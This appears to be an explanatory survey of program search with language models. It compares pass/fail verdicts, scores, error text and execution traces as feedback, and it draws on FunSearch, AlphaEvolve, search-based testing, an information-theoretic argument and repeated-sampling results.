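# Pass/fail feedback and richer runtime signals in program search by language models

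## Program search with a language model and the feedback it can receive

A language model can improve a computer program through repeated attempts. The model writes a new version, a second program runs it and returns the results, and the model uses those results in its next attempt. Over hundreds or thousands of rounds, the versions can become much better than the model's first attempt. Researchers have used this method to find new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms, and more recently to improve the software that surrounds language models.

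Much of the work on program search with language models concerns which versions of a program to build on and how many separate lineages to maintain. Lin, Nian and Fang (2026) point out in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* that what feedback to return from each trial has received much less attention. The feedback can be just a pass or fail result. It can also include error messages, a list of the lines of code that ran, or a complete log of the run. Because a language model reads text, it could in principle use any of these to work out what went wrong.

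### From random edits to a language model

The method descends from genetic programming, which John Koza's books made widely known in the 1990s. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, measures how well each one does, and makes new programs from the better ones by randomly replacing pieces of code or swapping pieces between two programs. Someone has to design the permitted alterations for each kind of problem, which is hard to do well. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model to make the alterations, since it has learned from a great deal of human code what a sensible change looks like. Others had already tried this on simulated robots and neural-network designs. FunSearch, the system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, used it to produce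 new mathematical results.

One of FunSearch's results concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie in a line. FunSearch wrote a program that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. But the search was inefficient. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model, and only four of 140 runs on the eight-dimensional problem found a set of that size.

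*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to its FunSearch system. AlphaEvolve can alter a whole file of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch alters a single function of at most 10 to 20 lines. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on the best general method, which needed 49. It needs only thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch. Novikov and colleagues list richer context and feedback in the prompt as a difference between the systems, but they also list a much stronger language model, so the reduction in samples does not measure the contribution of feedback.

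### One round of the search

A candidate is one program that the search proposes and tests. The proposer writes the next candidate. It is either a language model or an agent, which is a system that lets a language model call tools and act over many steps. The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate and reports the result. The archive stores earlier candidates with their results. Papers divide the search loop differently (*EvoMaestro* (2026) has four stages, Lin and colleagues have five), but the sequence is the same: select earlier candidates, build a prompt from them, propose a new candidate, evaluate it, and store it with its result.

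Selection means picking a parent, the candidate that the proposer will change, and often a few others as examples. A search that always picks the best candidate tends to get stuck among near-copies of it, so many systems pick at random with a bias towards high scores. FunSearch first groups the candidates that have identical scores on every input. It then picks group *i* with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

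where *s* is a group's overall score and *T*, the temperature, sets how strong the bias is. A group that scores higher than another by *T* is about 2.7 times as likely to supply the parent, and groups with equal scores are equally likely. The temperature falls as candidates come in, which makes the choice greedier, and after a fixed number of candidates it jumps back to its starting value. FunSearch also divides the archive into "islands" that evolve separately. Every four hours it empties the worse half of them and restarts each from the best candidate of a surviving island.

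Romera-Paredes and colleagues put two earlier programs into the prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and label them as version 0 and version 1 of the same function. The header of version 2 follows with no body, for the model to complete. The prompt conveys the programs' scores only through their order. AlphaEvolve's prompts show several earlier programs with their scores printed above them, and usually include the result of running each one. They also contain any background the user wants to add, such as equations or a relevant paper.

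The proposer then writes a candidate, either as complete code or as edits to the parent. In FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and several later systems, this takes one request to the model, which by default cannot run anything before it answers. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) points out this limit and replaces the single request with an agent that runs throughout the search and does its own experiments between formal evaluations. Such an agent can collect feedback that the evaluator never returns, which makes it harder to tell what information the proposer had when comparing systems.

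The evaluator runs each candidate on a set of inputs. FunSearch discards candidates that exceed the time or memory limit or produce invalid output. For each remaining candidate, it combines the scores across all inputs, for example by taking the mean. It therefore keeps no record of a candidate that crashes, so that candidate cannot appear in later prompts. In AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a function that returns one or more named numbers. The user can also arrange the tests in stages of rising difficulty so that poor candidates drop out early, which is useful when a single evaluation may take 100 hours of computing.

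All this assumes that someone can write an evaluator. An evaluator for mathematical constructions may be a few lines of code, but in other fields writing one is a large part of the work. For example, *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes building automatic checks as one of the persistent bottlenecks in the automated discovery of security vulnerabilities.

Finally the candidate goes into the archive, with accompanying information that varies by system, and the next round starts. Besides the code and the scores, *EvoMaestro* mentions the edits that produced the candidate and the model's written reasoning. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), adds a summary and ideas for improvement. *AgentDiscover* (2026) surveys a few recent systems that hand much of the search to a coding agent. In one of them, the agent reads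 the archive and decides what to change, without a selection rule.

The candidate in the loop can be a prompt or a harness instead of an algorithm. A harness is the code around a fixed language model that controls what input the model gets, which tools it has and in what order its steps run. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, describe it as the layer that turns a stateless model into an agent capable of long tasks. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) adds workflow graphs and rules for tool use to the list of things people have searched over.

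When the candidate is a harness, the evaluator has to run the model inside it on real tasks. Each trial then requires a full agent run, so fewer trials are practical and it matters more to learn from each one. The fault may also occur long before the failure it causes. For instance, a rule about what to store may do no damage until many steps later, when the model needs a fact that was not stored.

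### The kinds of feedback

Genetic programming edits programs at random, so an error message could not inform an edit. Feedback could act only at the selection step, by making some parents more likely to be chosen, and little besides numeric scores was useful for that. When a language model proposes the edits, feedback can also go into the prompt and influence the edit itself. *EvoMaestro* calls a language model's edits "deliberate and semantically meaningful", in contrast to the random changes of older methods. How deliberate they can be presumably depends on the information the model is given.

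The table sets out the main kinds, roughly in order of detail.

| Feedback | What it consists of | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A single pass or fail for the whole candidate | Did the candidate succeed? |
| Score | A number that ranks candidates, such as the share of tests passed or a running time | Is it better than the others? |
| Per-test results | A pass or fail, or a number, for each test | On which inputs does it go wrong? |
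| Error text | The message from a compiler, a crash or a failed test | What stopped the run, or which output was wrong? |
| Coverage map | A record of which lines or branches ran on a given input | Did this input reach that part of the code? |
| Sanitizer report | The message from checks compiled into the program, which stop it when it breaks a rule such as reading outside an array | Which rule did it break, and where? |
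| Trace | A step-by-step record of the program's execution, or of an agent's actions and tool calls | How did the run arrive at its result? |
| Archive | The stored candidates with their results, in some systems with their traces | What has the search tried, and what came of it? |

Replacing a pass/fail verdict with a score matters mostly for selection, because the search can then prefer one failing candidate to another. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that for FunSearch to work well, the feedback should quantify improvement rather than be a binary signal. Some problems have an obvious score. In MAX-SAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many of a list of logical clauses as possible, the evaluator can count the satisfied clauses. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search for proofs of theorems outside FunSearch's scope because they saw no clear way to give a rich enough score.

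A score can consist of several numbers. Novikov and colleagues report that optimising for several measures often improves results even on the one measure the user cares about. They suggest that programs which do well on different measures tend to differ in structure, so a prompt that mixes them gives the model more varied material. This explanation is a guess, and it concerns the variety of the examples rather than why any one candidate failed.

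Diagnostic feedback is any report that helps explain why a candidate got its result. The most basic kind is the per-test results. Two candidates that each pass four of six tests may fail different tests, which the total does not show. FunSearch keeps the per-test scores and uses them to form the groups described above and to choose parents, but it does not include them in the prompt, so the proposer has no access to them.

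Error text and sanitizer reports appear only when the machine can detect that something went wrong. A program that sorts a list in the wrong direction but runs to the end without breaking any rule of the language produces neither, unless a test compares its output with the correct one. A coverage map is available for every run, but it records only which parts of the code ran, not whether they computed the right thing.

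Traces contain the most information about a single run. Fu and colleagues list variable values and the program's control path among the records that a harness can feed back to a model. When the program being tested is itself a harness, the trace consists of the prompts, tool calls and outputs of the agent inside it. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives its proposer such traces from all earlier candidates. A line-by-line execution trace also includes everything in the coverage map, since it lists each line as it runs. Such a trace can be very long, because even a short loop may run a million times.

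Unlike the rest, the archive spans many candidates, which allows comparison. If one edit was followed by a better result and another by a worse one, the difference between the edits is evidence about the cause. In practice, the prompt often makes this comparison difficult. According to Lin and colleagues, prompts in current systems mostly contain whole programs with their scores, so the model has to infer which of many changed functions and constants affected which score. Their system automatically compares each candidate with its parent and records which named parts changed and how each measure changed.

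### A faulty median function

A small example makes the differences easier to follow. The C function below should return the median of a sorted array of *n* integers.

```c
double median(const int *a, int n)
{
    if (n % 2 == 1)
        return a[n/2];
    return (a[n/2] + a[n/2 + 1]) / 2.0;
}
```

C indexes arrays from zero and drops the remainder in integer division, so the middle element of an odd-length array is `a[n/2]`, which the function returns correctly. For an even-length array, the median is the average of the two middle elements, `a[n/2-1]` and `a[n/2]`, but the function uses indices that are one too high and averages `a[n/2]` and `a[n/2+1]`.

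Suppose the evaluator has six tests. Four use arrays of odd length, and the function passes them. The other two use arrays of length 2 and length 4, the latter being 1, 2, 3, 4, and the function fails both. The feedback at the two lowest levels of detail is then:

```text
verdict: fail
score:   4 of 6
```

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) criticize feedback this sparse in *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, which presents AgentFlow, a system that searches over harnesses. They write that recent harness optimizers rely on coarse pass/fail feedback. That is too sweeping, since the proposer of Lee and colleagues was already reading traces a month earlier. Liu, Shou and colleagues also make the more general claim that pass/fail feedback gives "no diagnostic signal about why a trial failed".

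## The argument that a pass/fail verdict makes search nearly random

Liu, Shou and colleagues are not alone in this complaint. *optimize_anything* (2026), which presents a general tool for optimising prompts, code and other text, points out that a single number shows that a candidate failed but not why. *TextBFGS* (2026), which concerns code optimisation, describes earlier methods that give a language model only scores as "blind trial-and-error". Behind such remarks is an argument with three premises:

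1. A verdict carries at most one bit of information, and far less when success is rare.
2. When every candidate fails, all of them lie on a plateau, and selection has nothing to work on.
3. If the proposer does not know the cause of a failure, its next edit is no likelier to hit the fault than any other edit.

The conclusion is that a search guided only by pass/fail verdicts does no better than asking for new candidates from scratch until one passes.

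On a plateau, where candidates all get the same verdict, feedback doesn't help the proposer choose a parent, and if it doesn't identify the cause of a failure, it doesn't help choose an edit either. The verdicts also carry too little information for the proposer to work out the cause by combining many of them.

### How much information a verdict carries

Information theory measures a message in bits, according to how much uncertainty it removes. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. If a candidate passes with probability *p*, its verdict carries on average

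$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This quantity, the entropy of the verdict, is also the most that the verdict can reveal on average about anything else, such as the location of a fault. It is one bit at *p* = 0.5 and falls towards zero as success becomes rare. For *p* = 0.001,

$$H(0.001) = 0.001 \times 9.966 + 0.999 \times 0.00144 \approx 0.011$$

At that success rate, a search that draws candidates independently needs 1/*p* = 1,000 trials on average to get its first pass. It has a 37% chance of getting no pass in the first 1,000.

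Most of this small amount of information comes from the rare pass. A pass carries about 10 bits, but it ends the search, so that information cannot guide later attempts. A failure carries 0.00144 bits, and 999 failures in a row together carry about 1.4 bits. Identifying one faulty line in a 1,000-line program takes about 10 bits.

The figure is low because of the success rate, though, not the pass/fail format. Programmers often find the change that broke a program by testing the version halfway through its history, then the version halfway through the remaining part, and so on. Each test gives a full bit of information, so ten tests can pick out one change among about 1,000.

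A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a video model to solve puzzles with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. This reward was informative enough for training on mazes, which the model could already solve fairly often. On two harder puzzles, FlowFree and Sokoban, the model almost never succeeded at first, so the reward gave it little to learn from. Training changes a model's weights, whereas program search changes only the next prompt, but in both cases the usefulness of pass/fail feedback depends on how often the model succeeds.

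### Plateaus and undirected edits

A search is often pictured as a landscape in which each candidate is a point and its score is the height there. Yoo's *Fitness Landscape*, a set of slides for a course on AI-based software engineering, uses the search for the pair of numbers (15, 15) as an example. One scoring rule gives 0 to the right pair and 10 to every other pair. The other gives each pair (*x*, *y*) its distance from the right one, |*x* − 15| + |*y* − 15|. Lower scores are better under both rules.

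Suppose that *x* and *y* are whole numbers from 0 to 30, so there are 961 possible pairs. Under the rule that gives 0 or 10, the 960 wrong pairs all get the same score, even those next to the answer. Under the distance rule, every wrong pair has a neighbour that is closer to the answer. A search that always moves to a closer neighbour reaches the answer in at most 30 moves, or about 120 trials if it has to check all four neighbours each time.

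On the plateau, past failures are useful only for avoiding repeats. Random sampling takes 961 trials on average with repeats and 481 without, which is why the search is only "nearly" random. Selection in program search has the same problem. If all candidates have the same failing result, they form a single group, and FunSearch's formula for choosing among groups has no effect.

Random edits illustrate the premise about edits most simply. To repair the faulty median function above by changing one character, the plus sign in `a[n/2 + 1]` has to become a minus sign. The function has about 80 characters other than spaces, and more than 90 different characters could replace each of them. A random one-character edit therefore repairs the function less than once in 7,000 tries.

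A proposer may also complete half of a larger repair and get no credit for it. If it lowers the first index to `n/2 - 1` and leaves the second index alone, the result for the array 1, 2, 3, 4 changes from 3.5 to 3. That is closer to the correct 2.5, but the test still fails and the score stays at 4 out of 6.

### The flag problem in software testing

Software engineers encountered this difficulty long before language models, in search-based testing. This technique automatically generates test inputs, such as one that makes a particular branch of a program run. It evolves inputs instead of programs and usually ranks them by branch distance, an estimate of how close a condition came to being true. For the condition `x == 42`, the branch distance is |*x* − 42|, so 50 is a better input than 500.

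Yoo's slides show how a small change in the program removes this guidance. Suppose the program stores the result of the comparison in a Boolean variable, `flag = (x == 42)`, and later tests `if (flag)`. Only true or false is available at the branch, so every input except 42 looks equally bad. If *x* is a 32-bit integer, the search must find one value among about 4.3 billion without guidance.

*FlagRemover* (2011) states that with such flags, search-based approaches "degenerate to random testing". The standard remedy is a testability transformation, which rewrites the program for the search so that the original comparison is available again at the branch. *FlagRemover* extended this remedy to flags set inside a loop, which earlier methods could not handle.

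Vogl, Schweikl and Fraser (2021) ran the most informative test of the remedy ten years later, in *Encoding the Certainty of Boolean Variables to Improve the Guidance*. They replaced each Boolean with a whole number that is positive for true and zero or negative for false. The size of the number reflects how close the Boolean came to having the opposite value. A method that checks whether a list is empty can then return different numbers for a list with one entry and a list with eight, though both mean false.

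Vogl and colleagues built this into EvoSuite, a tool that generates tests for Java programs. They ran EvoSuite 30 times on each of 57 classes, with and without the change, and gave each run ten minutes. Average branch coverage, the share of branches that the generated tests reach, rose only from 77% to 78%, and the median change was zero. Fifteen classes showed a statistically significant difference, and coverage went down in seven of them. The extra bookkeeping slows the search, which hurts results on classes that have no Booleans to transform.

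The remedy did work on the branches it was meant for. In one class, where several decisions depended on a Boolean that combined four conditions, coverage rose from 69% to 79%. Vogl and colleagues also found that the average success rate rose from 68% to 71% on the 1,761 branches that some runs reached and others missed. It rose by 17 percentage points on the about 220 of these branches where a measure of the landscape's ups and downs had increased.

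The overall gain was small because Boolean branches were much rarer than the researchers had expected. The transformation changed 2,064 branches and left 10,006 unchanged. Some of the Boolean branches were also easy to reach without it. These results support the claim that plateaus hurt a search, but they also show that the mechanism alone isn't enough to predict the size of the harm, which depends on how often the search gets stuck on a plateau and whether something else is limiting it.

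### The evaluation bottleneck in genetic programming

In genetic programming, the argument usually covers scores as well as pass/fail verdicts. In *Behavioral Program Synthesis*, Krawiec, Swan and O'Reilly compare the search algorithm and the evaluator to two parties exchanging messages. The algorithm sends a whole program and gets back a single number. The evaluator has run the program on many tests, executing many instructions in each, but almost all of that detail is lost. They call this the evaluation bottleneck.

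The argument's example is the 6-bit multiplexer, a standard exercise in which two of the six input bits form an address and the program has to return the one of the other four bits at that address. The six bits have 64 possible combinations, so programs can produce 2<sup>64</sup> different patterns of output. The score is a number from 0 to 64, which carries at most about 6 bits of information.

A single score hides which tests a program fails. It also leads the search to favour programs that pass the easiest tests, and those programs may be dead ends. Krawiec and O'Reilly conclude in *Behavioral Programming* that when the best candidates all have the same score, "random search becomes the only way to improve".

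Krawiec and O'Reilly also compare the information in a score with the size of the search space. For the 11-bit multiplexer, they count 2.93 × 10<sup>11</sup> programs that read each input exactly once, the shortest programs that could solve the problem. Picking out one of these takes about 38 bits, while a score based on 2,048 tests carries about 11 bits. They call it "very optimistic, if not naive" to expect an efficient search under these conditions.

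This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a search receives thousands of scores, not just one. In Krawiec and O'Reilly's own experiments, ordinary genetic programming, using only the score, solved the 11-bit multiplexer in 53% of runs with a population of 100 and in 97% with a population of 1,000. Runs with the smaller population evaluated at most about 25,000 programs each.

Krawiec and colleagues' remedy is to record execution traces and use them in the search. They give the example of computing a median, where a sensible first step is to sort the list. A program that sorts correctly but returns the wrong element may fail nearly every test, but its trace contains the sorted list, a sign that part of the program is worth keeping.

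To find such parts automatically, Krawiec and O'Reilly run a program on all tests and record its intermediate values in a table, with one row per test. They train a decision tree, a simple machine-learning model, to predict the correct output from these values. If a small tree predicts well, the program has computed something useful, even if its own output is wrong. The search rewards programs for this in addition to their ordinary score. It also stores the code that produced the useful values and inserts it into later candidates.

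Krawiec and O'Reilly tested six methods on 35 benchmark problems and ranked them on each problem by how often they found a perfect solution. The full trace-based method had the best average rank, 2.43. Ordinary genetic programming averaged 3.86 with the same population size and 3.10 with a population ten times larger, though the difference between 2.43 and 3.10 was not statistically significant. The trace-based methods solved five problems that ordinary genetic programming never solved, and missed one that it solved.

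The traces helped by giving the search better grounds for deciding which programs and pieces of code to keep. The edits were still random, and no part of the system tried to explain a failure, so Krawiec and O'Reilly's results are not evidence about whether a language model can find the cause of a failure in a trace.

### Learning from language feedback

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. A learner repeatedly chooses an action, which in program search would be a candidate program, and receives feedback in words. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner does not see directly. The learner tries to minimise its regret, the total difference between the best possible reward and the rewards of the actions it chose.

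The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward of every action. After each piece of feedback, the learner discards the hypotheses that conflict with it. This requires what Xu and colleagues call a hypothesis verifier, a function that measures how badly a hypothesis fits the feedback on an action.

The example given for this argument is a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner guesses heads and the reply is "match", the probability can't be 0, but it could still be 0.1 or 0.5. After a wrong guess, a reply adding that the coin seems to favour tails can help the learner decide between 0.1 and 0.5 much more than "miss" alone.

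Xu and colleagues define the transfer eluder dimension to measure how hard a problem is with a given kind of feedback. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after feedback on all the earlier ones. The reward is uncertain if two hypotheses fit that feedback but assign the action different rewards. If the dimension is small, feedback on a few actions determines the rewards of all the rest.

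They work out the dimension for a hidden solution of *L* steps, where each step is one of *S* options. The reward is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. The last column below gives the values for ten steps with four options each.

| Feedback on each attempt | Order of the dimension | With *S* = 4 and *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: whether all steps are correct | *S*<sup>*L*</sup> | 1,048,576 |
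| Position of the first wrong step | *S* × *L* | 40 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | *L* | 10 |
| Demonstration of all the correct steps | constant | 1 |

With only a pass/fail verdict, a failed attempt rules out nothing but itself, so the learner may have to try every combination. If the feedback also gives the position of the first error, the learner knows that all earlier steps are right and has to try only the options for that step. This splits the problem into ten small ones. If the feedback gives the correction, the learner doesn't have to try different options at all, so the number of options no longer matters.

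These figures are orders of growth, not exact numbers of attempts. For the ten-step example, simple strategies need at most 1,048,576 attempts with only a pass/fail verdict, 31 with the position of the first error, 11 with corrections and 2 with a demonstration. The 31 attempts are three wrong options at each of ten steps, plus the final correct attempt. The gap between a verdict and the position of the first error is still very large and grows exponentially with the number of steps.

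Xu and colleagues give a similar example with a hidden string of zeros and ones. If the feedback marks each position as right or wrong, the dimension is 1, because the learner can correct the string by flipping the wrong positions. With only a pass/fail verdict, the difficulty doubles with every added position. The marks resemble per-test results in the ideal case where each test depends on a separate part of the program.

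All this assumes that the set of hypotheses includes the true one and that the learner knows what reward each hypothesis implies for each action. The feedback can be noisy, but on average the true hypothesis must fit it at least as well as any other. Most importantly, the learner is assumed to have a working hypothesis verifier, which lets it interpret the feedback. A language model may not have one, and there is evidence that models misread feedback. Xu and colleagues themselves describe the evidence as mixed on whether models can form plausible hypotheses from past interactions.

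The dimension appears in an upper limit on the regret of HELiX, an algorithm that Xu and colleagues designed, so it also does not show that learning has to be slow. They note that some problems with an infinite dimension are trivial to solve. In the hidden-solution example, the verdict does force a long search, but only because nothing distinguishes one untried combination from another. Xu and colleagues also tested a version of HELiX built on a language model, and it outperformed ordinary prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper. That experiment compared ways of using the same feedback, so it does not test the differences in the table.

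### Where language models depart from the premises

A language model does not choose uniformly among all possible programs or edits. In the ten-step example, a learner that picks at random gets every step right about once in a million attempts. With a 50% chance of getting each step right, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, the success rate used in the entropy calculation. At 80% per step, it succeeds about once in nine. Better guesses make the search much shorter even when the feedback stays the same, and experiments on repeated sampling rely on this.

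This knowledge can also guide edits. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) presents HERO, a system in which the model proposes several separate edits at a time without seeing how any candidate performed. HERO then uses scores to choose which combination of edits to keep. The paper justifies this design by arguing that models know a good deal about how to improve a program even without performance feedback. If so, a model's edits can be better than random even when it isn't told why a program failed.

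How much this helps depends on what the model has learned. *Prior Knowledge or Search* (2026) examines language models on several optimisation problems, including code for particular hardware, and finds them good at exploiting what they already know and poor at open-ended search. On an unfamiliar problem, the model's guesses may be little better than chance.

*Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) directly compares language models with random search at finding numerical schemes for solving differential equations. The model describes the structure of a scheme, a solver calculates the coefficients, and a fixed evaluator accepts or rejects the result.

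| How the search proposed schemes | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 13.3% |
| Language models without an archive | 16.7% |
| Language models with only the structure of earlier schemes | 26.7% |
| Sampler based on expert knowledge | 50.0% |
| Language models with full measurements of earlier schemes | 55.0% |

Language models with no archive, or with only the structure of earlier schemes, did not do significantly better than random search. The claim that a poorly informed search is nearly random was therefore about right in this specialised field. The sampler based on expert knowledge reached 50.0%, which suggests that good prior knowledge can help almost as much as detailed feedback.

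The experiment shows the value of detailed measurements but not exactly how much worse search gets with only pass or fail, because none of its conditions isolates a bare verdict. De Curtò and de Zarzà also drew up the schedule of models and roles separately for each condition, which they acknowledge prevents a fully causal comparison. The strongest single scheme came from the condition with only structural information, even though that condition produced fewer acceptable schemes overall.

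A simpler weakness of the plateau premise is that most evaluators run many tests, so they can return a score instead of a pass/fail verdict. In the ten-step example, if the feedback is the number of correct steps, the learner can change one step at a time and watch whether the number changes. Two changes are always enough to identify the correct option among four. The learner then needs at most 22 attempts, compared with 31 when the feedback is the position of the first error.

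A score can therefore be as useful as a diagnosis when each part of a candidate contributes to it separately. This is rarely true of real programs. The half-repaired median function passes as many tests as the original, and one wrong line can make every test fail. The pass/fail argument then applies to the score too, at least for that part of the search.

Perhaps the largest gap in the argument is that it overlooks a model's ability to reread its own code. The entropy formula limits only how much information the verdict adds, not what the proposer can work out from the program and the task description. A programmer can find the fault in the median function by tracing it by hand for the array 1, 2, 3, 4. The argument was stronger for genetic programming because random edits cannot draw on such reasoning.

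A bare verdict may not prompt a model to reason successfully in this way. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions. After training with reinforcement learning, the model still failed all four attempts on 29% of the training questions. When asked to revise its answers and told only that they were incorrect, it corrected 7% of these questions. When given a step-by-step critique written by a model, it corrected 55%.

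Adding the correct final answer to the bare verdict did not help either, and the model again corrected about 7%. For these questions, the useful information seems to have been about the steps that led to the wrong answer. But the comparison probably overstates how much runtime reports could help a program search, because a critique can include the critic's own reasoning and corrections, while an error message or a coverage map cannot. Zhang and colleagues also did not report how many questions the model would have solved by simply trying again, so it might have corrected the same 7% without the verdict.

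The argument also assumes that a failure lies in a particular place that an edit could change. In de Curtò and de Zarzà's search, most failures had no such place. Among the schemes for which the solver found no solution, they could identify the conflicting group of requirements in 638, and 637 of these violated the same equations, which concern how the whole construction fits together. They also gave the models, at random, a chance to refine a failed proposal using a diagnosis. The evaluator accepted 20 of 42 refined proposals and 25 of 55 fresh ones, which is nearly the same rate. The detailed measurements seem to have helped by guiding the models towards better kinds of construction, rather than by showing them which part of a failed one to repair.

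## How far search gets with a verdict or a score alone

A search guided only by verdicts may be no better than repeated fresh attempts, but that matters only if fresh attempts work badly. If a model writes a correct program once in a hundred attempts, and each attempt costs a few cents, there is no need to know why the other 99 failed. The strongest argument for coarse feedback is therefore that a model that is good at proposing programs can succeed with very little information.

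### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling means sending a model the same prompt many times and keeping a candidate that passes. The proposer gets no feedback at all, and the verdict serves only to recognise success. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one pass is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

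If each attempt independently has a probability *p* = 0.01 of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, the chance rises to about 95%.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
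| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/*p* attempts.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how many problems language models solve when given up to 10,000 attempts at each. On CodeContests, which consists of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks for fixes to real issues in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Each attempt on SWE-bench Lite was a full run of an agent with tools for reading and editing the code, but no attempt could use the results of another.

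Repeated sampling was also sometimes cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The rise from 15.9% to 56% is much slower than the formula predicts for a single value of *p*. If every issue had had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 25 attempts would have solved about 99% of them. But the 15.9% is an average over easy issues and issues the model almost never solves. Extra attempts solve the easy ones quickly and the rest slowly. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) proposes a statistical model of such curves. In it, a quantity it calls the inference loss falls as a power of the number of attempts, so each halving of the loss requires multiplying the number of attempts by the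 same factor.

Brown and colleagues also tried eight Pythia models on CodeContests, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

Later work on formal proofs found the same divide. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is code, and the compiler checks every step. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model trained to write such proofs, on algebra problems at three levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, the model proved 25.3% of the theorems with one attempt and 62.7% with 64. On the middle level, 64 attempts raised the share only from 0.4% to 3.0%, and on the hardest level it proved none.

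Requena and colleagues also ran general-purpose models on 100 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. With 20 independent attempts per problem, each model proved around 5%. Having the model instead revise its last attempt using the compiler's error messages improved results more than any other component they tested, including notes on earlier attempts and a search tool for Lean's library. But this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the error messages from the effect of building on the previous proof instead of starting again.

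### Why a score changes the argument

AlphaEvolve and similar systems have found new results with little more than a score to rank their candidates. These results do not refute the argument about verdicts, because the evaluators return more than a verdict. One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator returns that sum, so the search can build on a packing that is better than most but still short of the record. If the evaluator returned only whether a packing beat the record, nearly all candidates would get the same result. AlphaEvolve's successes also do not show what a score alone can do, because its prompts usually include the results of running earlier programs.

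Some simpler loops make one change at a time and keep it only if it improves a single number, such as the program's running time. Each trial ends in a yes or a no, as with a verdict, but the test is whether the new candidate beats the current best, so the standard starts low and rises with each success.

Suppose a task needs five improvements in sequence, and each edit has a 10% chance of making the next one. If the score reflects every improvement, the search needs about 50 trials on average. If the evaluator reports only whether the finished program passes, the search has no basis for choosing which edits to keep, and the chance that five edits in a row succeed is one in 100,000.

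In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) point out that evolutionary algorithms typically assume graded scores, while a proof is either valid or not. To evolve formal proofs, they had a cheaper language model compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. They converted the comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and used the ratings to choose which proofs to develop further. These ratings reflect only a model's judgment of which attempts look promising, so they can guide the search but don't guarantee that it will lead to a proof.

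### Choosing which failed program to repair

A search can use scores to choose whether to repair an earlier failed program or start afresh, and which program to repair. Tang, Hu and colleagues studied this choice in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (NeurIPS 2024). Always repairing the program that passes the most tests can waste many attempts on one that further repair won't fix, while spreading attempts evenly across programs ignores their scores.

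Their method, REx, estimates for each failed program the chance that one more repair will make it correct. If the program passes a share *h* of the tests and the model has already tried to repair it *N* times, REx represents its belief about that chance by the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(1 + C h,\; 1 + C(1-h) + N\big)$$

where *C* sets how much weight the tests get. A Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* describes an unknown probability whose expected value is *a*/(*a* + *b*). REx draws one random number from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest number.

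With *C* = 20, a program that passes 80% of the tests starts with an expected value of 17/22, or 0.77. After 20 failed repairs, the value falls to 17/42, or 0.40, about level with an untried program that passes 40% of the tests. So REx starts with the programs that seem nearly correct and gradually shifts to others as repairs fail.

REx with GPT-4 needed about half as many requests to the model as earlier methods on the hardest class of competitive programming problems. The saving was two- to fivefold on a software verification task and smaller on a set of visual puzzles, and there was no saving on introductory programming problems. Given a large budget, REx usually solved only slightly more problems than the alternatives.

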